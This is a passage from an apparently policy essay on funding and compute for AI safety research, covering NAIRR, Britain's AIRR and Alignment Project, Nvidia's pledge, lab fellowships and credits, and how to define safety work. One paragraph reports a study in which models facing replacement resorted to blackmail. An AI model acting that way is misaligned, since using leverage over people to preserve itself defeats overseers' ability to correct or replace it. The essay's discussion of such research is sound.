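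By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk. Allen and Taufer report about 900 research teams and educators over its first two and a half years. Neither total separates safety research from the rest. A count of safety projects would also depend heavily on how safety is defined, because the pilot put it in the same category as reliability, security and privacy. A project that protects medical images from theft fits that category but has little to do with whether an AI system behaves as its developers intended.

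Project counts would also miss some indirect benefits. NDIF, which uses NAIRR resources, would count as one project, but its shared models can support many safety papers.

The pilot's stated priorities have changed since it began. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) quotes a call from that May which named "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as a focus, alongside cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing. In a 2026 version on the grants site Granted AI, the pilot instead seeks methods that help scientific discovery and improve "AI interpretability, security and trust". The new wording might be more welcoming to researchers who study models' internal activity, but those who study flattery or deception would have to present their work as research on trust, which reviewers might not accept.

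### An operations centre without new chips

In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the Operations Center will coordinate the organisations that provide resources, build a single website where researchers can find and use those resources, train and support users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a permanent service.

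The award is $7 million a year, whereas the task force's plan would have cost about $433 million a year. But most of the task force's money was for resources such as chips, while the operations centre's money is for organising resources that others provide. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $7 million would pay for 35 engineers, who could help safety teams that are short of them. Spread over about 360 research teams and educators a year, the pilot's average so far, the award comes to around $19,000 each.

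The centre may not change who gets computing time. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-active universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the time. Those figures predate nearly all of the pilot. They suggest that free access alone does not bring in people at smaller institutions, who may have no colleague to show them how to apply or help when a job fails.

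NSF also runs ACCESS, an older programme that allocates time on many kinds of research computers. It approves small requests quickly and holds competitions for large ones. A PhD student who needs 200 GPU-hours for a fine-tuning study could reasonably start there. However, the award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, and the new operations centre is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will run.

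NAIRR has no permanent legal status. Members of Congress introduced a bill to establish it, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced legislation for the same purpose in 2026, according to MeriTalk, but NAIRR was still a pilot when the operations centre began. NSF can keep supporting it from its ordinary budget, but without a law, a later administration could more easily change NAIRR's purpose or let it lapse.

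### State and regional computing

Funders outside the federal government may pay for some of the new chips. In 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, with one award per state or region. Each hub is a consortium of universities, state and local governments, companies and charities that together pay for a shared computing system. NSF's money pays for coordination, technical staff, and training for teachers and researchers.

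This arrangement gives local partners a reason to contribute, because their own researchers and students will use the machines. It also lets a state with a rich university or a generous donor build far more than one without. NSF says the purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A hub could give computing time to a team that studies AI itself, but the announcement does not reserve any for safety research.

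The legal purpose of CalCompute, California's planned public cloud computing cluster, includes safety. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly regulates frontier labs. It also calls for a consortium to plan the cluster, which would advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by supporting research that benefits the public and giving more people access to compute. The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California, and its plan is due by January 1, 2027.

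That part of the law takes effect only after the legislature funds it, and the law itself provides no money. Even with a budget, the consortium's job is to write a plan, so researchers would still have to wait for someone to fund and build the cluster. The word "safe" in the purpose might help a safety researcher argue for a share of the machine, but it doesn't guarantee one, since a medical team could equally argue that its work makes AI safer for patients.

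### Britain's public supercomputers

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers for AI. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Dawn, in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Isambard-AI could finish one training run from the study that filtered biology text in about three hours, if the team had the whole machine and the run could use all its chips efficiently. Isambard-AI's CPUs have a different design from those in most servers, so a team may have to adapt its software first.

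Safety was part of the original case for the AIRR. When the government announced a large expansion in November 2023, it promised priority access for AISI, the public body then called the AI Safety Institute. That promise gives no special access to university teams or nonprofits doing safety research.

By 2026 the government was also using the AIRR to support British companies. In April its £500 million Sovereign AI fund gave six start-ups access, with up to 1 million GPU-hours available to each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*. Their fields are:

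- biological foundation models
- engineering biology
- world simulation
- AI agents
- national security
- infrastructure for running models

The fund took options to invest in some of the companies and was discussing access with about 30 others. Its stated aims are economic growth and less dependence on foreign technology firms.

A million GPU-hours, the maximum for each of the six start-ups, is a large allocation by the standards of safety research. Isambard-AI would take almost eight days to supply it with every chip running, and up to 46 days to supply all six companies. At the October 2026 price for an H100, each company's maximum would cost about $2.7 million. A safety team with the same allocation could train about 60 models of the size used in the biology-filtering study.

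This shows that the UK has enough public compute for large safety experiments, and that how much of it safety researchers get depends mostly on priorities. The start-ups may still be a good use of the machines.

### The Alignment Project

AISI runs a separate fund for safety research, the Alignment Project. It supports work on designing AI systems that don't try to do dangerous things, and on preventing systems that do try from succeeding. The fund opened on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

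OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined the fund in February 2026, bringing its total to over £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers the gift. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying the money does not influence how the fund selects projects.

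#### Who applied and who won

Applicants began with a short form that allowed 500 words for the research problem, 500 for the timetable and results, and 200 for the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, which were whether the idea was relevant, feasible, new and likely to lead to something people could use, and whether the team could carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a researcher from the institute for a few weeks to improve the proposal. That researcher had no vote in the final decision, which made it less likely that someone would approve a project out of loyalty to it.

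More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. So about one application in 13 succeeded, but more than half of those on the shortlist did. The winning projects came from eight countries, as DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports. (DSIT is the government department that AISI belongs to.)

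Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI has described £27 million both as the money available for research and as the amount it awarded in the first round. If the second description is right, the average grant was about £450,000. A grant of that size could pay two or three researchers for a year or more, which most public computing programmes can't do.

The projects vary widely in how much compute they are likely to need. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and may need very little. The Tübingen team, which the fund also supported, needed only an estimated ten GPU-hours for its largest training stage. Physicists at Stanford want to test a new method for training models "at meaningful scale", which could take a great deal. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post from the fund's launch, calls the fund's research agenda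 surprisingly theoretical. When OpenAI announced its gift, it said it supported theory because today's main methods for building AI may not last, and ideas that don't depend on them could still be useful.

#### How much compute the fund supplies

At the launch, Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes the compute as coming from both Amazon and Anthropic. The fund now offers credits for model APIs and cloud computing. AISI's announcement of the awards does not give the total compute that the 60 projects received.

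Amazon's £5 million is worth about $6.7 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. At Amazon's price of $5.97 an hour for prepaid H100 time, that would buy roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours, or about 18,700 for each of the 60 projects. A project with that average share could train one model of the kind used in the biology-filtering study, but not a second for comparison. If most projects needed only a few hundred hours, several others could have had far more than the average.

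The maximum allocation for one AIRR start-up is nearly as large as all the compute Amazon's credits would buy for the whole Alignment Project. This comparison excludes compute that other companies may have given and any that grantees bought with grant money. The fund allows grantees to spend grants on access to computing, but it does not normally pay for equipment that would mainly be useful after the project ends, such as a cluster for later work.

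#### Nonprofits and independent researchers

The Alignment Project takes applicants of any nationality from universities, nonprofits and companies. Independent researchers can also apply, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may match them with an organisation to manage the grant (AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). PhD students can join a project but usually can't lead one, because the leader needs an employment contract with the organisation that receives the money. Companies may be offered equity investment instead of a grant.

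The payment schedule is harder on small organisations than the eligibility rules are. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. A nonprofit with a £1 million grant spread evenly over a year would have to spend about £83,000 before the first payment arrived. A university can usually cover that, but a nonprofit with little in the bank may not. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Credits help because a team can start its experiments without paying a cloud bill and waiting to be reimbursed.

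#### Money from the labs

Labs that give money to the fund could influence which projects it selects, because its guidance lets each coalition member score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was a member from the start, so the rules would have let it influence selection, though nothing suggests that it did. OpenAI's statement that it has no influence would be easier to check if AISI published which funders scored which proposals.

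When asked whether grantees needed approval to publish, AISI said that any restrictions would depend on the project and on who was funding it. A team whose findings might embarrass a lab would be wise to get its right to publish in writing before accepting a grant.

#### The second round

In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

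AISI's website gives no reason for the change. The institute may have wanted to see what the first 60 projects produced, or it may have had no more money to give. Any researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application could not submit it. AISI has offered smaller grants through its Challenge Fund, but at £50,000 to £200,000 they are a poor replacement for a team that needed £1 million. The fund also covers subjects such as cyberattacks, and it provides compute case by case.

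### General resource or reserved programme

The clearest examples of the two approaches are NAIRR, which gives compute to people who mostly have salaries already, and the Alignment Project, which can pay for both compute and salaries.

| | NAIRR pilot | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI research and science that uses AI | Alignment and control of AI |
| Projects supported | More than 800 since 2024 | 60 in its only round so far |
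| What a project gets | Computing, data, models and software | £50,000 to £1 million, plus possible cloud and API credits |
| When people can apply | Every month | July 30 to September 10, 2025 |
| Time to a decision | About two to six weeks | About two months planned |
| Who can apply | People at American institutions, including nonprofits | People of any nationality at universities, nonprofits and companies; independents through a host |

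A general resource can supply more compute to safety even if safety gets only a small share. Suppose the resource has $G$ GPU-hours a year and gives a share $s$ of them to safety, while a reserved programme has $R$ GPU-hours. The general resource supplies more when

$$s > \frac{R}{G}$$

Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million chip-hours a year, and Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project would buy about 1.1 million. If safety research got more than about 2.4 per cent of Isambard-AI's time, it would receive more compute from the machine in a year than from all the credits. This calculation treats the two kinds of chip as equal and assumes that the machine never stops, so the true threshold is a little higher. It also counts all safety compute as equally useful, however well the programme chooses its projects.

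The Alignment Project's reviewers know the subject, which gives it an advantage in choosing projects. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. They should be better than a general panel at identifying a test that a model could easily recognise as a test, or a method that many people have already tried. But a small group of experts can share blind spots. If they all think an approach is hopeless, a researcher who disagrees may have a better chance with reviewers who only ask whether the project is feasible and needs the chips.

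How soon researchers get access depends more on when a programme accepts applications than on how long it takes to review them. The Alignment Project planned to tell applicants its decision about two months after the deadline, which is reasonable for a grant of up to £1 million. It announced the awards in February 2026, five months after the deadline, though the winners may have known earlier. But someone who had a good idea in October 2025 could not apply. Closed application windows are common. *After the Award* (2026) considered 15 access programmes and left out three because their deadlines had passed, including a cloud pilot under the AIRR. NAIRR's monthly cycle suits safety research better, since a new model can raise urgent questions within days of its release.

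Governments change their minds about both kinds of programme. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the pilot it had required continued and got its operations centre the following year. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved £500 million of planned spending on the AIRR within a month, then announced in January 2025 that it would expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. The Alignment Project lost its promised second round within six months of announcing its first awards.

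These are only three cases, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The NAIRR pilot has supported people in all 50 states and in many fields, so many politicians have constituents who would complain if it closed. Few people outside AI safety would notice if the Alignment Project ended. But a general programme can survive while its support for safety shrinks. NAIRR's calls have already moved from "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" towards AI for science.

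A nonprofit in Kenya or India can't apply to NAIRR without an American institution, but it could have applied to the Alignment Project. This matters because researchers in any country might find a fault in a model that people use everywhere. A national programme has to justify its spending to its own taxpayers, so it will probably always be less open to foreigners than a fund with money from several governments and charities.

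A government that already owns a large computer could combine the two approaches by reserving a small part of it for safety research and having a specialist body choose the projects. The UK could do this with AISI's reviewers and the AIRR's chips. Matching Amazon's credits would take about nine days of Isambard-AI's year, compared with up to 46 days for the six start-ups. Other users would need to get the reserved time back whenever safety teams weren't using it, and AISI would still have to find money to pay the people who run the experiments.

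## Compute donated by AI companies and chip makers

On October 14, 2026, Nvidia pledged to donate $250 million worth of computing resources to Britain over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA. AI labs were already giving researchers smaller amounts, mostly as credits for their own models. These donations can cost the giver much less than their stated value, and researchers who depend on them have a reason not to annoy the company that provides them.

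### Nvidia's pledge

Nvidia won't hand over any machines. It will pay UK-based cloud companies in its partner programme, and researchers will use chips that those companies run in the UK. Nvidia names three recipients:

- BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford, which works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people
- SOFAIR, a laboratory led by University College London, which explores new open-source designs for AI
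- Imperial College London, for safety engineering and robotics

These three will share part of the compute, but most will go to other UK researchers in AI safety and security. BOLD and SOFAIR exist largely to invent new kinds of AI, but Nvidia says all the donated compute will go toward agent safety and security.

The pledge comes to $50 million a year. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that buys 20 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips all year. This is roughly two-fifths as many chips as Isambard-AI has. It would cover almost 1,300 of the training runs in the biology-filtering study, or give about 570 researchers four GPUs each for the year. Still, by the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research used more than $50 million of compute in a single month.

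Nvidia has not said who will choose the projects, how much the three named institutions will get, or what price it used to value the gift. It says that the choice of cloud companies, the technical design and the commercial terms are still to be agreed. The price makes a large difference:

| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours for $50 million | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (illustration) | 20 million | 2,283 |
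| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 18.2 million | 2,083 |
| $3.53 (median advertised price) | 14.2 million | 1,617 |
| $5.97 (Amazon's prepaid price) | 8.4 million | 956 |

Rental prices will also change over five years. If they rose by 20 per cent a year from $2.50, the last $50 million would buy only 9.6 million hours. If they fell by 20 per cent a year, it would buy 49 million. If Nvidia instead promised a fixed number of hours on a specified chip, it would bear that risk, and it can predict chip prices much better than a university can.

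The announcement mentions no money for salaries. If the 570 researchers in the example above cost $150,000 a year each, the total would be about $86 million a year, well over the value of the compute. Existing grants will cover some of this, and a few teams training large models could use all the chips with far fewer people.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons to donate compute. Its cloud partners buy its chips, and Nvidia (2025) had already announced that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with up to 120,000 of its GPUs. One partner, Nscale, was to install up to 60,000 of them. The donated compute would use less than 2 per cent of the 120,000 GPUs and give the chosen companies a reliable customer. Some of the research will use Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running agents securely, and its Sentry reference design. Researchers who learn these tools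 may keep using them and may persuade others to do the same.

### Fellowships at the labs

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is a pilot programme that offers people from outside the company a monthly stipend, mentors, API credits and other compute support from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They can work on subjects including safety evaluation, the oversight of agents and severe misuse. Mentors can give them valuable advice about which ideas have already failed, but fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so their own experiments are limited to what a paying customer can see.

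Anthropic's fellowship is bigger, with about $15,000 a month for each fellow's compute, or $60,000 over the four months, according to its website. If a fellow spent all of it on H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would pay for about 21,900 GPU-hours, or seven or eight chips running the whole time. That is enough for one of the biology-filtering runs with some left over. An advertisement for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026 listed a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, so the programme spends roughly as much on a fellow's compute as on their stipend. According to the same advertisement, Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with open models and public APIs instead of its internal systems. It does not sponsor visas, and fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

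More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. If each had received $60,000 of compute, the total would be about $12 million, a quarter of what Nvidia has promised for one year. Not all of the spending now goes to safety, since the cohort starting in January 2027 also has tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

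Both labs supply the fellows' income, compute and supervisors, so by the test used earlier this is research inside the labs, even though OpenAI describes its programme as supporting independent work. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects in line with the company's priorities, and fellows choose and shape them. This is a sensible way to train people. Fellows get close supervision, which is scarce elsewhere, and more than 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship. The programme adds to the supply of safety researchers, but it also gives Anthropic the first chance to hire them, and more than 35 per cent of fellows then joined the company full-time.

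### Credits for other researchers

Researchers who want to keep their current job and choose their own research question can apply for API credits. Anthropic and OpenAI both usually give $1,000. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says that the company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, may reject any of them for any reason, and can't explain its decisions. OpenAI is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support, but its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits applications to people at universities, other research organisations and nonprofits, so researchers with no institution can't apply.

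| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000, rarely more | Up to $1,000 |
| Subjects | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society |
| Decisions | Once a month | Once every three months |
| Expiry | Not stated | After 12 months |
| Models | Standard public models | Public models |
| Exemption from usage rules | No | No |

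At a cent per answer, $1,000 buys 100,000 short answers, enough for the illustrative study of ten models under five conditions described earlier, but only three attempts at a long agent task budgeted at $300 each. The researchers in Chen and colleagues' study would have earned $1,000 in less than seven hours, so an application with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth about 40 minutes of their time. The schemes therefore make most sense for students and for researchers in places where $1,000 buys more.

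UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic opened a scheme for scientists who use AI in their research, with up to $20,000 in credits for each successful applicant. The standard limit for safety researchers is $1,000. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the much larger number of safety applicants, but I would not take the $1,000 limit as evidence of how much a lab can afford to give.

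Anthropic's credits for safety researchers don't cover fine-tuning or unreleased models, which the company reserves for a very small number of testing partners. Anthropic lets some researchers use models it has withdrawn from general sale, but they must apply separately and pay the normal price. This partly addresses Bucknall and Trager's complaint that experiments become impossible to repeat once a model is withdrawn.

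Anthropic also holds researchers who receive credits to the same usage policy as everyone else. Researchers who need an exemption to test how Claude handles harmful requests must already be working closely with an Anthropic employee, who can ask for one internally.

OpenAI's rules are harder to reconcile. Its credit scheme invites proposals on how people might misuse its models and what sort of adversarial testing would help. But an October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. OpenAI might regard testing as solicited once it has approved a proposal, but it says recipients must still follow the policies. A suspended researcher can appeal, but it would be safer to get written permission before starting such a project.

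### What a credit costs the giver

The face value of a credit is what the recipient would have paid for the same service. It usually costs the giver less. The recipient may let part of it expire, and the company doesn't have to pay its own profit margin on the rest. If the recipient would never have bought the service, the company loses no sale. The cost of a credit with face value $F$ is therefore about

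$$C = uF\,[\,d + (1-d)\,m\,]$$

where $u$ is the share that the recipient uses, $m$ is what it costs the company to supply one dollar's worth of service, and $d$ is the share of the used credit that displaces a sale. A sale can disappear because the researcher would have paid anyway, or because the company's chips are full and it has to turn another customer away.

In an example with invented figures, a researcher uses 70 per cent of a $1,000 credit, each dollar of service costs the company 40 cents to supply, and a tenth of the use displaces a sale. The credit then costs the company $322. If its chips are so busy that all of the donated use displaces sales, the cost rises to $700. Anthropic has reported more demand than it had compute for, so at busy times its credits may cost it close to the full price of the service researchers use.

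If a credit costs a company $322 and is worth $700 to a researcher, giving it away is an efficient form of charity. But treating its face value as cash is misleading, because a credit can cost the company less than that and also be worth less to the researcher. If a cloud company values its gift at Amazon's price of $5.97 per H100-hour, a $1,000 credit buys about 168 hours, which the researcher could have rented elsewhere for $459. At the same prices, $50 million of donated compute would be worth about $23 million to someone who could shop around.

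Unlike a lab, Nvidia will be paying other companies. If it pays them the full $50 million a year, the gift will cost it close to that at first, but it may recover some of the money. To use invented figures again, if the cloud companies spent 40 cents of each donated dollar on extra Nvidia hardware and Nvidia made 70 cents of profit on each dollar of hardware, it would recover 28 cents of every dollar it gave.

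Some announcements of donated compute are much larger. On October 8, 2026, the White House said that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits and AI tools to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. The Vanguard USA lists $1 billion from Nvidia, which is four times Nvidia's British pledge, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million from Anthropic. The programme is for science in general rather than AI safety, but Anthropic's share would cover 150,000 of its standard awards to safety researchers.

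The White House did not say over what period the companies would deliver the credits or how they had calculated the values. If a chip maker, a cloud company and a lab each used their own list prices, the total combines figures that are not comparable. Such pledges would be easier to compare if the companies stated how many hours on which chip, or how many tokens from which model, recipients will get each year.

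### Whether gifts bend the research

A donor can influence research without asking anyone to change a result, because it decides which subjects to support, and recipients who hope for more support can guess what it would prefer to read. Nvidia's programme covers useful subjects, including secure agents, the security of open models and practical defences against threats. A study of whether governments should restrict the sale of advanced chips would also bear on AI safety, but it doesn't obviously fit the programme, and I would be surprised if many applicants proposed one.

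Recipients with more to lose probably defer more to their donors. A student who loses a $1,000 credit can replace it from savings or a small grant. An Anthropic fellow may have a full-time job at stake. A university group that gets most of its compute from Nvidia and has built several doctoral projects around it would be in serious difficulty if the support ended, so it has the strongest reason to be tactful.

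Medicine has much more experience with sponsors' influence on research. Drug trials funded by the manufacturer tend to reach more favourable conclusions than other trials do, even when nobody has falsified anything. The sponsor can get a better result by comparing the drug with a weak treatment or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. A safety researcher can similarly pick tests that a model is likely to pass, or never write up the ones it failed.

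The evidence about AI research is thinner. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the safety and ethics researchers in their survey, and several doubted the rigour or neutrality of research by companies. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, said that labs have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that people believe them because they employ the best scientists. Bo and colleagues also cite a finding that industry papers receive more citations than academic ones, so any bias in them would spread further, and *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla that compares the technology industry's threat to academic integrity with that of the tobacco industry. The interviews show that researchers are worried, but not that company money has changed any results. They also dealt mainly with research on human subjects.

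The comparison with drug trials fits well when the donor sells the thing under test, as when a researcher uses OpenAI's credits to test an OpenAI model, or a team uses Nvidia's compute to test whether OpenShell can contain a dangerous agent. It fits badly when a team uses Nvidia's compute to study deception in Qwen, because Nvidia gains little whether or not the team finds any.

Some evidence also counts against the objection. Anthropic's fellows stress-tested 16 leading models from several labs in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some from across the industry resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. A company trying to suppress alarming results would not have published this or advertised it to applicants. Still, a lab that tells the public AI is dangerous has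 less to fear from such a finding than from one showing that its own safeguards don't work. Outsiders also can't know how many possible projects mentors never pitched.

Researchers face a more concrete risk of losing access with API credits than with chips, because a lab can suspend their accounts. OpenAI's *Early access terms*, which cover safety research on services it has not fully released, let the company review prompts and answers and withdraw access without notice. They also forbid researchers from training a model on the answers. This rules out a common kind of experiment, fine-tuning an open model on another model's output to see which behaviours it picks up.

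### Safeguards and who has them

Several donors can pool their money so that no recipient depends on a single donor. OpenAI gave to one such pool, the Alignment Project, and its gift makes up about a fifth of the fund. If one of five equal donors withdrew in anger, recipients would lose 20 per cent of their support instead of all of it. Pooling helps less if each donor can still favour particular projects, as the Alignment Project's scoring rules allow.

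A third party can choose the recipients. Bo and colleagues suggest that nonprofits act as intermediaries, so that academics can use a company's resources without its commercial interests directing their work. This protects their independence only if the nonprofit can approve projects that the donor dislikes. Anthropic's fellowship looks a little like this arrangement, because Constellation manages the applications and interviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, so Anthropic still controls the research agenda.

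A long commitment lets a team publish an awkward result without losing its compute the following month. Nvidia's five-year commitment is far better in this respect than a four-month fellowship, but it is to Britain as a whole. If individual teams have to reapply for compute every six months, they will be as worried about losing it as before.

The donor can also give up any right to block or delay publication. A 2024 version of OpenAI's research policy is a good model. Under it, OpenAI welcomed papers about its API, including ones that exposed weaknesses in its models, and did not require authors to warn it in advance. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack gave up some of that freedom in return for seeing far more of OpenAI's data than any API user does.

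| Programme | Several donors? | Who chooses? | Length of support | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's UK pledge | No | Not announced | Five years in total, not announced for each team | Not announced |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No | OpenAI | Just under five months | Research output expected, no approval rules announced |
| Anthropic Fellows | No | Constellation runs interviews, Anthropic's mentors propose projects | Four months | Public output expected, no approval rules announced |
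| Anthropic's API credits | No | Anthropic | A single award | Not stated |
| OpenAI's API credits | No | OpenAI | One year | Papers welcome without notice, under the 2024 policy |

None of these programmes has all four safeguards, and the labs' schemes were probably never meant to. A $1,000 credit hardly needs an independent committee, but Nvidia's pledge does, because it could become the main source of compute for much of British safety research. The pledge's terms are still open, and Nvidia could add safeguards without reducing the amount of compute it gets credit for giving. Before the first team gets any chips, it could let a public body such as AISI choose the projects, guarantee each team its hours for the length of a doctorate, and promise in writing not to ask to see papers before publication.

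Bo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. The requirement should cover donated compute and its source as well as cash. Otherwise, a team that received compute but no money from a company might sincerely report that it had no industry funding.

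## Deciding who gets the compute and for what work

Whoever chooses the projects for Nvidia's British programme will have to decide what counts as safety research, which applicants get chips, whose jobs run first and which experiments are too dangerous for a shared machine. Every other compute provider faces the same decisions.

### What counts as safety research

A provider can't accept every project described as safety research, because a team that wants free compute can describe almost any work on language models that way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests one way to tell safety research from other AI research. Mainstream AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, so the 0.1 per cent of cases a model fails on a safety test matter more than the 99.9 per cent it passes.

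*Safetywashing* (2024) adds a comparison with capability. It defines differential safety progress as technical improvement that benefits a system's safety more than its other attributes. Combining the two ideas, a provider could count a project as safety research if its main result would do at least one of these things:

- show when or why a model behaves in harmful or unintended ways
- make that behaviour rarer than it would be in an equally capable model

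The words "equally capable" matter most for methods that make models both more obedient and more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers used it to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, but it also helped turn chatbots into products people would pay for.

Suppose a new version of RLHF cuts a model's compliance with harmful requests from 10 to 4 per cent and also raises its coding scores. To apply the definition, the team needs a second model, trained some other way to reach the same coding scores. If that model complies with 9 per cent of harmful requests, the new method accounts for most of the improvement. If it also complies with only 4 per cent, greater capability probably explains the change. Training the comparison model takes compute, so a provider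 that asks for one should pay for that compute.

A benchmark for dangerous behaviour fits the definition when a team builds it, but developers may later train their models on it. The models might then behave better in general, or only improve on questions of that type. A provider can ask the team to keep some tasks private so that someone can check which has happened.

Some benchmarks measure mostly capability from the start. *Safetywashing* tested dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer could raise its safety score just by building a stronger model. One way to check for this is to calculate a partial correlation:

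$$\rho_{bo\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{bo} - \rho_{bc}\,\rho_{oc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{bc}^2)(1-\rho_{oc}^2)}}$$

Here $b$ is the benchmark score, $o$ is the behaviour it is supposed to predict, and $c$ is capability. Suppose the benchmark has a correlation of 0.5 with good behaviour and 0.9 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.55 with good behaviour. The partial correlation between the benchmark and good behaviour, controlling for capability, is then only about 0.01, so the benchmark adds almost no information about behaviour beyond what a capability test would provide.

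*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) made this kind of correction for about 20 models. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with a separate measure of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), but at only 0.13 with a measure of agentic misalignment. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure something other than capability, but a good score on it is weak evidence about other kinds of safety. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too.

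An interpretability project can produce a result that speeds up training and that nobody could have foreseen when the team applied for compute. Suppose researchers studying where a model stores facts discover that many of its layers do very little, and a lab uses this to train models more cheaply. I think the project should still count as safety research, because its question was about how the model works. If the provider punished the team, the next team would have a reason to keep quiet about a similar result.

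The provider should require teams to tell it before they publish results that mainly help people build stronger models, and should settle in advance who can ask for a delay. This may conflict with its other rules. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, runs a large academic cluster. Its *Compute Governance Guidelines* (approved June 2024) require users to release their code, data and other results freely by the time they publish. A safety cluster with the same rule would need an exception for results that mainly help people build stronger models.

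### Capability spillover

A project can meet the definition of AI safety research and still do harm if it speeds up the development of dangerous AI systems more than it helps people control them. If this capability-spillover objection holds for most research outside the frontier labs, supplying compute would be a mistake even if the money had no better use.

The usual reply is that outside projects are too small to matter. If all of Nvidia's $50 million a year for Britain went into capability research, it would equal about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its second-quarter 2026 rate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued similarly about RLHF that he expected capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, and that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which quotes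 him, answers that advancing capabilities has much greater downsides than it may appear to, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify it.

The relevant measure of a project is how much safety it adds for each unit of capability. Comparing its capability contribution with the whole industry's doesn't settle much, because its safety contribution is also small by that standard. The amount of compute a project uses is also a poor guide to the harm it could do, since a method that cost $1,000 to discover can be useful to every lab that reads about it. The public-good argument for outside research applies equally to capability findings.

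Besides the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work, Gan considers genuine safety work that itself advances capability. The model allows for this by letting safety compute do some of the work of capability compute. The speed of capability research, relative to the starting speed, is

$$m = \left(\frac{x + \chi s}{x_0 + \chi s_0}\right)^{1/2}$$

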